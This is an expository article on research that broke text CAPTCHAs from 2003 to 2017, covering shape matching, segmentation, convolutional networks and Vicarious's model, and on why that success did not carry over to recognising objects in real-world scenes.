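# Object recognition in cluttered scenes: why reading characters on scrambled backgrounds did not predict real-world vision

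## Reading characters in clutter, and what success was expected to show

Object recognition is a task in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with pictures and video. A program must name the things in an image, which becomes hard when other things surround the target, overlap it or look like it. From about 2000, researchers tested programs on an unusual version of the task, reading letters and digits drawn over texture, noise, stray lines or other characters. Many of these tests were CAPTCHAs ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), a term for any puzzle that a computer can generate and mark, and that most people pass but programs of the time fail.

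Websites adopted CAPTCHAs to stop bots from signing up for accounts. Some researchers also expected that a program able to pass them would mark progress in general vision. Within a few years, programs matched or beat people at identifying single characters in clutter, but later systems still made errors with ordinary objects on unfamiliar backgrounds.

### A distorted word and a street photograph

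This section uses two images to introduce its vocabulary. The first is a CAPTCHA showing the word "horse" in bent, uneven letters over a mottled texture. The second is a photograph of a woman at the kerb outside a cluttered shopfront, with mannequins in the window, posters on the glass and a parked bicycle in front of her legs.

Recognition means naming the target, which is "horse" in the CAPTCHA and "person" in the photograph. The CAPTCHA is known to contain a word, but a program given the photograph may first have to determine whether it shows a person, and where. This step is called detection, and its output is usually a box around the object. Segmentation is more detailed and assigns parts of the image to particular objects or characters, such as one stroke to the "r" and another to the "s", or one dark patch to the woman's coat and another to a mannequin's. Figure-ground segregation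 separates a shape from its background, such as ink from texture or the woman from the shop.

Clutter is anything in an image that hides the target or that a program can confuse with it. *Shape-based Recognition Of Wiry Objects* (2003) describes a method that trains a classifier to decide whether each edge pixel, a point where brightness changes sharply, belongs to the object or to the clutter, and discards the clutter before looking for the object. People make such decisions without noticing. In The New York Times, one of the people behind a picture-based test at Google pointed out that anyone can spot a parrot among leaves, while a computer struggles to "segment out the parrot".

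The task is difficult partly because segmentation and recognition depend on each other. A program could compare the "r" with stored letters if it had already found where the letter ended, and it could find where the letter ended if it had already identified it as an "r". Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, described one way to handle this in WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017). His company's program tries to explain every pixel using the characters it has learned, so it can infer that part of an "A" is missing because a "B" is in front of it. The same reasoning would let a program infer the woman's legs behind the bicycle.

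Programs of this kind learn from training images labeled with the right answers. Researchers then score them on separate test images, which often come from the same source. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a system trained on and those it is given later. The CAPTCHA might have a new font or texture, and the photograph might show snow, dusk, or a city with other kinds of shops. George's example was a network that has seen hundreds of thousands of As and Bs, each alone, and has trouble when an A overlaps a B. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) reports a related weakness in networks trained on artificially generated CAPTCHAs. The networks broke the puzzles with very high accuracy but were brittle.

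Two types of system recur in this history. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image in successive layers, so that early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes. A training procedure adjusts the filters, example by example, until the network's answers on the training images are mostly right. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. A user can give it the street photograph and ask whether anyone is about to step into the road, and the answer doesn't have to come from a fixed list.

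### A test worth losing

CAPTCHAs began as a way to stop bots from abusing websites. The search engine AltaVista had used a character puzzle since the late 1990s to keep bots from stuffing its index. In September 2000 Udi Manber, Yahoo's chief scientist, brought a similar complaint about chat-room bots to computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, as Robinson recounts in *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* (2002). The Carnegie Mellon group produced Gimpy, which required users to type three of several distorted, overlapping words. Yahoo chose a one-word version, EZ-Gimpy, because it was wary of driving away human customers.

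Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues argued in *CAPTCHA* (2003) that nobody can prove that no program will ever pass a test that people pass, because the human brain is itself, on their view, a program that passes it. Cryptographers also rely on an unproven assumption when they build ciphers, namely that an attacker cannot factor very large numbers in reasonable time. A CAPTCHA can similarly rest on an AI problem that specialists agree is beyond current programs. Its designer builds the test so that any program with a high pass rate would amount to a solution to that problem. Websites can then use the test to tell people from bots unless someone breaks it, in which case a useful AI problem has been solved, possibly with the help of research by spammers.

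The argument depends on two conditions. First, the test must be public, including the code of the generator (the program that draws the images), with only the random numbers used to make each puzzle kept secret. Von Ahn and colleagues illustrate the reason with a test that takes paragraphs from a secret book. An attacker who obtained the book could pass without advancing AI. Second, the underlying problem must be worth solving for its own sake. Nick Hopper, one of the group, told Robinson that better vision programs might scan the whole Library of Congress, and that programs able to filter out background noise might lead to better hearing aids. Von Ahn told her that he wanted people to break the tests "because we want people to do good AI".

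How much the world gains from a broken test depends on how someone breaks it. The argument guarantees a solution only to the problem as the designers stated it, which covers one set of images and distortions. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that no formal proof tied the success of the first program to defeat Yahoo's test to reading under other distortions, and they urged researchers to "strive for solutions that generalize". Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley who would soon co-write that program, had already told Robinson that writing a dedicated program for each puzzle was feasible but a waste of effort, since a simple change to the puzzle would defeat it. Early attacks on several CAPTCHAs had in fact led mostly to small refinements that blocked the particular attack. Henry Baird, a specialist in character recognition, thought even dedicated programs were harder to write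 than they looked, because they had to cope with so many variants. If he was right, such a program could be a real advance on a narrow puzzle, but that doesn't show that the advance extends to other problems.

The 2003 paper's precedent is chess, a precisely stated problem that programs eventually mastered. Chess is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that solving one problem brings wider ability. Ten years after that paper, Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* used Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, as its example of "narrow artificial intelligence".

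### From words to people

Malik and his student Greg Mori still took up the challenge, using methods meant for recognizing objects in general. Their program read EZ-Gimpy 92% of the time and passed full Gimpy 33% of the time. Their paper, *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), made the more ambitious claim that identifying words in severe clutter "provides valuable insight into the more general problem of object recognition in scenes".

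Vision researchers had several reasons to use the test. Its clutter was adversarial, meaning that the designers had chosen it to confuse programs. The generator was public, so researchers could make as many new test images as they needed, at a time when many collections of object images were small. Recognizing words, like recognizing objects, also raises the question of whether to find the parts first or the whole at once. In Gimpy, where words overlap, even people often can't read a letter-sized patch, though the entire word is clear.

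Mori and Malik wrote on their project's web page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, that finding the letters T, A, M and E and joining them into "TAME" was akin to finding hands, feet, elbows and faces and joining them into a human figure. They used the same general framework to compare everyday objects and to track people in video. Other researchers made the same connection. *Shape Context and Chamfer Matching in Cluttered Scenes* compares two shape-matching methods on hands in cluttered images and on EZ-Gimpy words.

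The comparison has some support in what Mori and Malik report, which is that clutter made of other real objects, such as the overlapping words of Gimpy, made recognition much harder than the heavy textures of EZ-Gimpy did. The street photograph contains both kinds of clutter. Brickwork is texture, which a program can learn to ignore, but a mannequin has a head, shoulders and a coat, each of which could plausibly belong to a pedestrian. Mori and Malik also named limits that matter for the photograph. Their words were flat, so they didn't vary in appearance as a three-dimensional object does when it turns, and synthetic images have no shading or lighting. They judged that a large supply of images with difficult clutter outweighed these drawbacks. That is reasonable for a study of clutter, but it leaves open how well a program would do when pose and light also vary.

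### The Vicarious announcement of 2013

The expectation reached a wide public ten years later. In October 2013 Vicarious (2013), the start-up George had founded with D. Scott Phoenix, announced that its software solved CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others with success rates of up to 90%. George called modern CAPTCHAs "a snapshot of the challenges of visual perception" and said that solving them in a general way had required the company to understand how the brain does it. The company listed robotics and medical image analysis among the eventual uses. George described CAPTCHA to Scientific American as "a stepping stone" to a general algorithm for vision.

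The company considered a CAPTCHA "broken" at a success rate of 1%. That makes sense as a security standard, since a bot can try thousands of times and needs few successes. But it doesn't measure vision, so a claim about vision has to rest on the 90% figure and on how the program reached it.

George argued in Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs* that letters in a CAPTCHA vary in shape, sit in clutter and overlap, and that general vision has to deal with all of these. He and Phoenix added that their program needed only ten examples per letter, while other methods needed thousands. Real scenes do share these difficulties, but they may also be hard for other reasons. The same article gave an early reason for caution. The program could not read the house numbers from Google Street View that Google had just added to its own CAPTCHA, so changing from drawn characters to photographed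 ones was enough to make it fail.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks then at New York University, attacked the announcement as hype. His post and George's reply both reached the mailing list of NuPIC, an open-source machine-intelligence project. LeCun wrote that recognising objects in images "is much, much harder than breaking CAPTCHAs", and that some deep-learning systems, which are networks with many layers, already recognised objects with decent accuracy. He added that a twenty-year-old system could segment and recognise strings of characters at the same time, and that anyone can claim success on a dataset they made themselves. He wanted results on a public benchmark such as the ImageNet challenge, in which programs from many groups name the objects in the same photographs.

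George replied that CAPTCHAs contain many of the problems that make general vision hard. He said the 90% figure came from 10,000 puzzles downloaded from Google's service, which anyone could inspect, and that the letters in LeCun's old demonstration were well separated. His reply answered the complaint about home-made data fairly well but was weaker on the comparison with objects. George said his system recognised objects too, but Phoenix told Popular Science the company was not ready to announce its accuracy on animals in photographs.

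Other specialists were cautious because they lacked evidence. Vicarious had shown a video but published no paper. Nils Nilsson, a historian of AI at Stanford and George's former teacher, told Scientific American that it was probably "a pretty good advance" but that he would need to know more. Von Ahn, who had by then received some fifty claims to have beaten his invention, found it hard to say how much better this one was. He thought work on computer vision would at least have applications even if the approach proved a dead end, and the magazine gave the example of a self-driving car that identifies pedestrians straying onto the road. He told Popular Science that he would be amazed by a program that could identify what was in any picture it was given. *CAPTCHA is Dead, But the AI Winter Lives On*, a commentary in Popular Science, questioned why a company with humanlike machine vision would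 demonstrate it on CAPTCHAs instead of on household furniture or X-ray films.

Vicarious published its method four years later in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (2017). The paper describes a single process for recognition, segmentation and reasoning, and still suggests that some of the model's properties may matter on the way to general AI. The company's researchers were later more reserved about the field as a whole. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020), George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli wrote that AI was solving narrow tasks but remained far from human intelligence in flexibility, versatility and efficiency.

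### A strong claim and a weak one

Phrases such as "stepping stone" and "valuable insight" can be read as a strong claim or a weak one, and the evidence has to be judged against each. The strong claim is that a program that passes the character test has solved vision, because whatever lets it read "horse" on a texture will also let it find the woman at the kerb. The weak claim is that a better score on the test goes with better vision, so a program that reads more cluttered words than another will tend to do better on street scenes, though both may do badly.

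Hardly anyone explicitly defended the strong claim. George came closest when he tied a general solution of CAPTCHAs to an understanding of the brain, but even he called it a step in that direction. Mori and Malik claimed only that researchers could apply lessons from work on words to scenes. This is closer to the weak claim, but it concerns methods more than scores.

A single program that passes the character test but fails on photographs that people find easy can refute the strong claim. It would not refute the weak claim, which is about a tendency. Testing the weak claim requires scoring many programs on both characters and scenes and checking whether the two scores rise together. Even if they do, faster computers and larger training sets may have raised both over the years without either ability helping the other. It also matters why a program scores higher on characters. EZ-Gimpy drew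 on a dictionary of 561 words, and exploiting that list would not help a program recognize pedestrians, though getting better at telling strokes from texture might.

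## How machines learned to read cluttered characters

Programs passed the early character tests in two ways. Some first found each character and then identified it, while others looked for a whole word or string at once. Between 2003 and 2017, researchers tried both approaches on CAPTCHAs that websites have since retired and on digit collections built for research. Separating finding from identifying let them measure each step on its own, and on the harder tests the main obstacle was finding the characters.

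### Matching shapes against a dictionary

The program with which Mori and Malik read 92% of EZ-Gimpy words worked by comparing shapes. The program runs an edge detector over the image and samples points from the edges it finds. For each sampled point it then records where the other points lie. This record is called a shape context. It resembles a dartboard centered on the point, with spokes that divide the board by direction and rings that grow wider with distance. If *p* is the point at the center, the shape context is a count for each cell *k* of the board:

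*h*(*k*) = number of other points *q* for which *q* − *p* falls in cell *k*

Such a table of counts is a histogram, and this one is called log-polar because its cells are defined by direction and the logarithm of distance. The cells are smaller near the center, so the histogram records nearby strokes precisely but changes little when distant ones shift slightly. Two points at the same place on differently bent copies of an "h" therefore have similar shape contexts, while a point elsewhere on the letter has a different one. For the CAPTCHAs, Mori and Malik also stored the main direction of the edges in each cell, so they could compare which way the strokes ran as well as where they were.

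The program begins with fast pruning, because comparing every stored letter with every position in the image in full detail would take too long. It stores about 100 shape contexts for each of the 26 letters, taken from clean images. It takes only 30 to 50 points from the CAPTCHA, picking them where the texture changes because the edge detector fires nearly everywhere on a mottled background. Each point votes for the letters whose stored shape contexts resemble its own, and for the position each letter would have. The program scores each letter on its best few matches only, so points that landed on clutter have little effect. This leaves between 5 and 30 candidate letters, each with a position.

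Next, the program links two candidate letters if the second is to the right of the first, without too much overlap or too large a gap. Chains of linked letters spell possible words, most of them nonsense such as "ghxr". The program keeps a dictionary word only if every run of three letters in it (for "horse", these are "hor", "ors" and "rse") occurs somewhere in the chains. It then checks that a single chain spells the whole word. Usually, between one and ten of EZ-Gimpy's 561 words remain.

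Only these remaining candidates go through detailed matching, the slowest step. The program pairs points on a stored letter with points in the image that have similar shape contexts, bends the letter smoothly to bring the pairs together, and repeats. A letter that needs a lot of bending, or still matches poorly afterwards, gets a bad score. The program averages each word's letter scores and outputs the word with the best average.

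Mori and Malik generated 200 EZ-Gimpy images, used nine to adjust settings and tested on the other 191. The letters-first method just described read 158, or 83%. A second method, which looked for whole words, read 176, or 92%. It used shape contexts stretched to reach about four characters to either side of the central point.

They had designed the second method for Gimpy, which shows ten words in overlapping pairs. The first or last two letters of a word are often its clearest part, so the program uses them to narrow a 411-word dictionary to a few candidates. It then assumes one candidate is present, removes the edge points that word accounts for, and searches the remaining points for the other word in the pair. The method passed the test on 33% of 24 Gimpy images.

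The scores of 92% on EZ-Gimpy and 33% on Gimpy exaggerate how much harder word clutter is than texture, because Gimpy requires three correct words and EZ-Gimpy only one. As Mori and Malik point out, a program that got each word right 70% of the time would get three right only about 34% of the time. Their program found at least one correct word in 92% of the Gimpy images, at least two in 75% and all three in 33%. That averages two words out of three, and this 67% is a fairer figure to compare with the EZ-Gimpy score. The gap is still large, especially since on Gimpy the program could choose its three most confident answers and had a smaller dictionary to search. But the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 24 Gimpy images.

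### Locating characters, then classifying them

In 2004, Chellapilla and Simard of Microsoft described a method that used no dictionary and found the characters separately from recognizing them. Their paper was *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, where "human interaction proof" is another name for a CAPTCHA. For each of six tests then in use on the web, they wrote a simple routine to separate the characters from the background and trained a convolutional network to identify the characters it found. They labeled 2,500 puzzles of each kind by hand, using 2,000 to train, tune and test the network and 500 to test the separation routine.

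A program passes a puzzle only if it finds all the characters and names every one correctly. Let *s* be the share of puzzles in which the routine finds the characters, *r* the share of located characters that the network names correctly, and *n* the number of characters. If mistakes on different characters are independent, then

success = *s* × *r*ⁿ

On the puzzle used by the email service Mailblocks, *s* was 0.888, *r* was 0.959 and *n* was 7. A network that reads 96% of characters correctly gets all seven right only about 75% of the time (0.959⁷ ≈ 0.746). Multiplying 0.746 by *s* gives an overall success rate of 66%.

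The table gives Chellapilla and Simard's results for all six tests. The fourth column, calculated from *r* and *n*, gives the chance of naming every character once the routine has found them.

| Test | Characters found (*s*) | Each character named (*r*) | All characters named (*r*ⁿ) | Average length (*n*) | Puzzles passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 75% | 7 | 66.2% |
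| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 50% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 78% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 61% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 30% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 48% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

Chellapilla and Simard concluded that most errors came from segmentation. Their figures support this for four of the six tests, but on Mailblocks and Register.com the program failed more puzzles by misidentifying characters than by failing to find them. The figures better support their other conclusion, that segmentation separates weak tests from strong ones. On the two hardest tests *s* was only 17% and 10%, against 56% or more on the other four, while *r* stayed between 82% and 96% on all six. Google's puzzle had no texture or stray lines, but its warped letters, which often touched, made the routine fail nine times in ten.

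The low values of *s* also reflect how early the researchers stopped. They considered a test broken once a program passed it more than once in 10,000 tries, so a crude segmentation routine was enough, and they wrote that better routines would score much higher on Google's puzzle. They still spent most of their programming time on segmentation. Each test needed its own routine, while the same kind of network, trained afresh for each test, named the characters in all of them.

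The EZ-Gimpy result also suggests how much a dictionary helps. The program passed 34% of puzzles without one, while Mori and Malik's program passed 92% with a list of about 600 words. The two programs differed in other ways, so the word list may not explain the entire gap, but even a random guess from that list would be right about once in 600 tries.

Finding characters is harder to learn than naming them because the program must reject everything that isn't a character, such as the right half of an "m" joined to the next letter, or a loop formed where two stray lines cross. A network that names characters chooses among only a few dozen answers, and its training images can include many examples of each. Chellapilla and Simard observed that invalid patterns, by contrast, are usually too numerous to sample. A training set can contain only a tiny fraction of them, and the network will accept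 many of the rest as characters. The program must also test many positions in the image, and each is another chance for a false alarm.

The researchers illustrated the problem by running a trained network over every position in one eight-character puzzle. It found the real K and Y, but also reported a 7 or a 9 in several places where there was none. If 12 of 20 candidates are false, there are 125,970 ways to pick eight characters, and only one is right. If 24 of 32 are false, there are more than ten million. Reading order rules out many of these combinations. The researchers proposed choosing among the rest by multiplying the network's probabilities for each character, but they had no results for this method yet.

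Chellapilla and Simard used the finding to design harder puzzles, one of which Microsoft adopted for Hotmail registration. Its clutter consisted of arcs that could plausibly be pieces of characters. People solved even extreme versions surprisingly well, which the researchers took as a sign that humans are far better than computers at segmentation.

### People against a network on single characters

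*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) compared how well people and machines name a character when they don't have to search for it. Both saw a single character at an approximately known position. The study used 31 characters, the capital letters and digits without I, O, Q, 0 and 1, which are easy to confuse. All were in Times New Roman at one nominal size, with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

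Each of seven experiments increased one kind of distortion or clutter. The characters went from very easy to read to nearly unreadable, well beyond what a website could expect its users to read. Local warp ripples the edges of the strokes, and global warp bends the whole character. Foreground arcs have the same color as the character and can look like extra strokes. Background arcs have the background's color and cut the character into pieces. Arc density, in the table below, is the number of arcs relative to the area of the image.

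For each experiment, the researchers trained a convolutional network on 90,000 characters, tuned it on 10,000 and tested it on another 10,000. The human participants were 44 employees of a large software company, aged 21 to 58, all with normal or corrected vision. They typed their answers for ten characters in each setting, working at their own pace and averaging 19 seconds per set of ten.

| What increased | People | Network |
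|---|---|---|
| Local warp (levels 20 to 80) | Very accurate up to 40, poor from 60 | Above 99.5% up to 60, above 96% at 80 |
| Global warp (levels 120 to 300) | Gradual decline, always above 85% | Same pattern, slightly better |
| Thin foreground arcs (density 0.5 to 2.5) | Accurate up to 1.5, then a quick drop | Above 95% throughout |
| Thick foreground arcs (density 0.5 to 2.5) | Accurate at 0.5, then a rapid drop | Also a large drop, but much better than people |
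| Thick foreground arcs that do not cross the character | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Thin background arcs | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Thick background arcs | Few errors below 1.5, then a mild drop | Almost unchanged |

The network equaled or beat people in all seven experiments. They tied only where the task was easy for both, and the network's lead was largest at settings where people could hardly read the characters. Thick arcs caused the worst results of the study when they crossed the character, but did almost no harm when they didn't touch it. Clutter beside a character matters little to a reader who already knows where the character is. In a full puzzle, the segmenter would also have to reject these arcs as false candidates.

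The comparison favored the network in one respect, because it had learned from 90,000 examples of the same distortion used in the test, while the participants relied on ordinary reading experience. Some of the network's lead at extreme settings may therefore come from practice with unusual shapes. Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that a character test could no longer get much of its security from recognition and would have to rely on segmentation. They also remarked that people probably segment and recognize the characters at the same time when they read such a puzzle.

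### Digits on noise, photographs and fragments

Other researchers built their own cluttered tests, which let them change the background without changing the characters. Most began with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits on blank backgrounds. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures*, Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) replaced the blank background with random noise in one version and with patches from 20 photographs in another. A third version had photographic backgrounds and digits rotated by any angle. They hoped such sets could be intermediate steps between digit reading and real-world tasks.

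None of the programs that Larochelle and colleagues compared was designed specifically for images. The support vector machine classifies an image by its similarity to selected training examples. The simple network had one hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output. The deep belief network had three hidden layers, which they first trained one at a time without labels. They trained every program on 10,000 images and measured its errors on 50,000 others.

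| Background | Support vector machine | One-layer network | Deep belief network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 3.0% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Random noise | 14.6% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Photographs | 22.6% | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| Photographs, rotated digits | 32.6% | 42.2% | 28.5% |

Photographs caused more errors than noise for every program. Larochelle and colleagues suspected this was because neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so they form patches and edges that a program could mistake for parts of a digit. In random noise, each pixel is independent of its neighbors. To test this explanation, they made six sets of noise in which every pixel had the same range of brightness but neighbors resembled each other to different degrees. The more alike the neighbors were, the more errors the programs made and the smaller the deep networks' advantage became.

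Since the range of brightness never changed, the structure of the background must have caused the extra errors. Mori and Malik had likewise found with Gimpy that clutter made of words was harder than texture. Larochelle and colleagues called the result "preoccupying" and expected deep networks to need changes before they could handle real-life problems. Their largest networks would not fit in memory for NORB, a collection of larger images of toys with varied lighting and backgrounds.

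Clutter can also be made from other digits. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014), Mnih, Heess and colleagues placed a digit at a random position in a larger blank image and scattered pieces of other digits around it. The program had to name the one complete digit. A piece could contain the same curves and strokes as the target, so detecting a stroke was no longer enough.

Their model processes an image as a series of "glimpses", each a small sharp patch surrounded by progressively blurrier ones, and never takes in the whole image at full resolution. After each glimpse it chooses where to take the next, and it names the digit after the last one. The training data did not label the right places to look. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and training made it more likely to choose positions that had led to rewards.

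On images 60 pixels square with four pieces of clutter, the glimpse model had an error rate of 5.23% after eight glimpses, compared with 7.83% for a convolutional network of about the same size. On images 100 pixels square with eight pieces, the rates were 10.83% and 16.51%. Mnih and colleagues suggested that the glimpse model did better because it could avoid looking at the clutter. But clutter still roughly tripled both error rates on the smaller images, from about 1.9% for the glimpse model and 2.3% for the convolutional network. The convolutional network had only one convolutional layer, and a deeper one might have closed the gap.

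Later attention models used the same task with images 100 pixels wide. *DRAW* (2015) made the glimpse smoothly adjustable, so ordinary training could improve its position directly instead of by trial and error. *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (2017) reports an error rate less than half that of the best earlier models.

### One network for the whole string

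In December 2013, two months after Vicarious announced its CAPTCHA software, a Google team described a network with no separate segmentation step. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to read house numbers in street photographs so that Google could place buildings on its maps. Their convolutional network takes an image cropped around a house number. It outputs probabilities for the length of the number and, for each of five positions, probabilities for the ten digits. The probability of a complete reading is the product

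P(number) = P(length is *n*) × P(first digit) × … × P(*n*th digit)

They give an idealized example, a photograph of the number 175 next to the edge of a door. The network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a length of three, and 0.09 to a length of four because the door edge might be another digit. It assigns 0.9 to each of the digits 1, 7 and 5, so the reading "175" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. It assigns 0.2 to the door edge being a 1, so the reading "1751" has a probability of 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.013. A separate segmenter of the 2004 kind would have had to keep or discard the door edge before the network identified any digit. This network keeps both possibilities and compares the probabilities of the complete readings.

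Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the network's early layers locate and separate the digits and the later layers identify them. As evidence, they showed that accuracy rose with depth, up to eleven hidden layers, and that shallower networks were less accurate, however large they were. These results fit their explanation but don't directly show what each layer does.

They counted a house number as correct only if the network read every digit correctly. It read 96% correctly on a public collection of about 200,000 house numbers, and 91% on a much larger internal collection from more than a dozen countries. The network could also decline to answer when its confidence was low. On the public collection, it could answer about 96% of the time with 98% accuracy, which the team gave as the level of human operators.

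A similar network, trained on millions of images from the hardest category of Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles at the time, transcribed 99.8% of 100,000 test images correctly. By the 2004 formula, achieving that rate on eight-character strings requires the network to identify about 99.97% of characters correctly, even if it makes no segmentation errors. The team concluded that distorted text on its own had lost much of its value as a test.

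The puzzles designed to defeat computers were therefore easier for this kind of network than photographs of house numbers. Part of the difference comes from wrong labels and some ambiguous images in the internal collection. But the photographs also had shadows, blur, objects in the way, and numbers that ran diagonally or vertically.

The network also received images already cropped around the house number. It solved segmentation within these crops, which is a smaller task than finding a house number in a street. For the public collection, the researchers cropped each image using the labeled positions of the digits. For the internal one, an automatic method estimated the center of the house number and cropped around it. In Google's mapping work, a separate detection stage found the numbers in the large street panoramas and required most of the computation.

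### Learning characters from fewer examples

The Google network needed millions of training images, but Vicarious designed its recursive cortical network, the program behind its 2013 announcement, to learn characters from very few examples. Most convolutional networks assume little about what an image contains, while Vicarious built in some structure it called "scaffolding". Its model treats an object as separate from its background, and the object's outline as separate from its surface, so it can represent the shape of an "A" independently of the color or texture that fills it.

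The program finds the characters in an image through message passing, in which connected parts of the model repeatedly exchange estimates of what is likely to be present. A possible stroke makes the letters that contain it more likely, which in turn makes the other strokes of those letters more likely. The program segments and recognizes letters at the same time, because identifying a letter also identifies which pixels belong to it. According to *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, the program needed no rules written for particular CAPTCHAs, whereas Chellapilla and Simard had needed a custom routine for each test.

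Phoenix told The World (2017) that the company had delayed publishing the paper in *Science* until technology companies could update their tests. Jefferson Public Radio (2017) reports the paper's success rates as 66.6% on reCAPTCHA, 64.4% on BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo's puzzles and 57.1% on PayPal's. Inside Science puts human accuracy on reCAPTCHA at 87.4%.

These figures are well below the 90% that Vicarious announced in 2013 and the 99.8% of the Google network. They don't show which program read the puzzles better, because the puzzles may have differed and the Google network had far more training data. The paper's stronger claim is that the recursive cortical network outperformed deep networks on a benchmark of text in photographs while using data 300 times more efficiently. This was progress, since the software had failed on photographed house numbers in 2013, but the task was still to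 read characters.

Inside Science also reports that the program was more robust than other leading models to small changes in the spacing between characters. This is probably because it learns what each letter looks like and then works out an arrangement of letters for each new image, so it does not need to learn the usual gap between neighbors. A network trained on complete puzzles can learn the generator's spacing along with the letters, and may then make errors when only the spacing changes.

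## What the character tests held fixed

A CAPTCHA's generator keeps many properties, such as letter spacing, constant or within set limits from one puzzle to the next. A program can rely on any of these properties because it is tested only on images from that generator. Success on character tests therefore does not establish general vision ability, as is clear from the formal definition of a solved AI problem behind CAPTCHAs.

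### Solved for one distribution

Von Ahn and colleagues define an AI problem as a triple (*S*, *D*, *f*). *S* is a set of instances, such as all the images a generator can draw. *D* is a probability distribution over *S*, which gives the chance of each image coming up. *f* gives the right answer for each image. A program *A* solves the problem at level δ if

Pr[*A*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)] ≥ δ, for a random *x* from *D*

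If δ is 0.9, the program must be right at least 90% of the time on images drawn from the distribution *D*. The full definition also sets a time limit for each answer and requires a certain share of people to score above δ. Von Ahn and colleagues asked readers not to inspect the triple "with a philosophical eye", because they did not mean it to cover every problem in AI.

For image tests, they build *D* from a distribution *I* over undistorted images and a distribution *T* over transformations, such as the warps a CAPTCHA applies to a word. The generator picks an image *i* and a transformation *t*, and shows the solver *t*(*i*). The solver must recover *i* or give its label, such as "horse". In both cases they assume that the solver has "precise knowledge" of *I* and *T*, so an attacker can study the fonts, textures and word list before writing any code.

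The definition therefore guarantees very little about other images. If a share *q* of the images in a new setting come from *D*, the program's guaranteed success rate is only *q* × δ, because it might fail on all the others. A program that reads 92% of EZ-Gimpy words would be guaranteed only 46% in a setting where half the images were EZ-Gimpy puzzles. On a street, *q* is zero, so the program might still do well, but its CAPTCHA score can't guarantee it. Even within *D*, the score is an average, so a program with a 92% success rate could fail on every puzzle with a particular texture if that texture appears in no more than 8% of puzzles.

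Changing the question can weaken the guarantee even when the images stay the same. Von Ahn and colleagues describe a test called MATCHA, which shows an original image and a distorted one and asks whether the second came from the first. They prove that a program with success rate η on this test can be used to recover the original from a distorted image with a success rate of at least

η / (1 + 2*N*(1 − η))

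where *N* is the number of possible originals. With 1,000 originals and a success rate of 99% on MATCHA, the guaranteed rate is less than 5%. The reason is that such a program may wrongly match up to 2% of unrelated pairs. When it compares a distorted image with all 1,000 originals, about 20 false matches may compete with the true one.

Von Ahn and colleagues called distorted text "a somewhat easy instance" of their image problems, because most of the others do not reduce to matching 62 characters (26 capitals, 26 small letters and ten digits). They also distinguished solving a problem for one choice of *I* and *T* from solving it for every choice. One application in their paper, hiding messages in ordinary-looking pictures, requires a program that works for any images and any distortions an opponent might apply. They point out that if no such program exists, some choice of *I* and *T* must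 still be hard, and a designer could build a new CAPTCHA on it. The strong claim about character tests requires something close to this general solution, but the programs that beat Yahoo's test solved only one case.

### What a generator decides in advance

*Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) lists the choices that the designer of a character test has to make: the character set; how far characters may shift, rotate or change size; the shapes used as clutter; the type of warp; the textures; and whether the strings are random, pronounceable or taken from a dictionary. The generator then makes every puzzle within those settings.

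The Microsoft attacks depended on such settings. EZ-Gimpy's letters were always black, whatever the background, so on puzzles without a grid of lines the program could pick out the letters with a brightness threshold and a size check. Ticketmaster's stray lines were thinner than its characters, so a standard operation that erases thin shapes removed the lines and left the characters. Every Mailblocks puzzle had exactly seven characters. No such rules hold for a cluttered shopfront, where a coat may be any color and a bicycle frame may be as thin as the lettering on a poster.

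The table compares some of the conditions that character tests held fixed with those on a street.

| | Character test | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | A few dozen characters, or a list of words | No complete list |
| Shape | Flat, always seen from the front | Solid, seen from any side |
| Lighting | None | Sun, dusk, shadows, reflections |
| Target | Always present | Often absent |
| Labeled examples | As many as the generator can draw | Someone has to label each photograph |

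The short list of answers matters most when the words come from a dictionary. An eight-character string of random letters and digits has more than a trillion possible values, but an EZ-Gimpy puzzle has only 561, so a program that can read only part of a word can often infer the rest. Chellapilla and colleagues compared the effect of a dictionary to that of using fewer characters and shorter strings.

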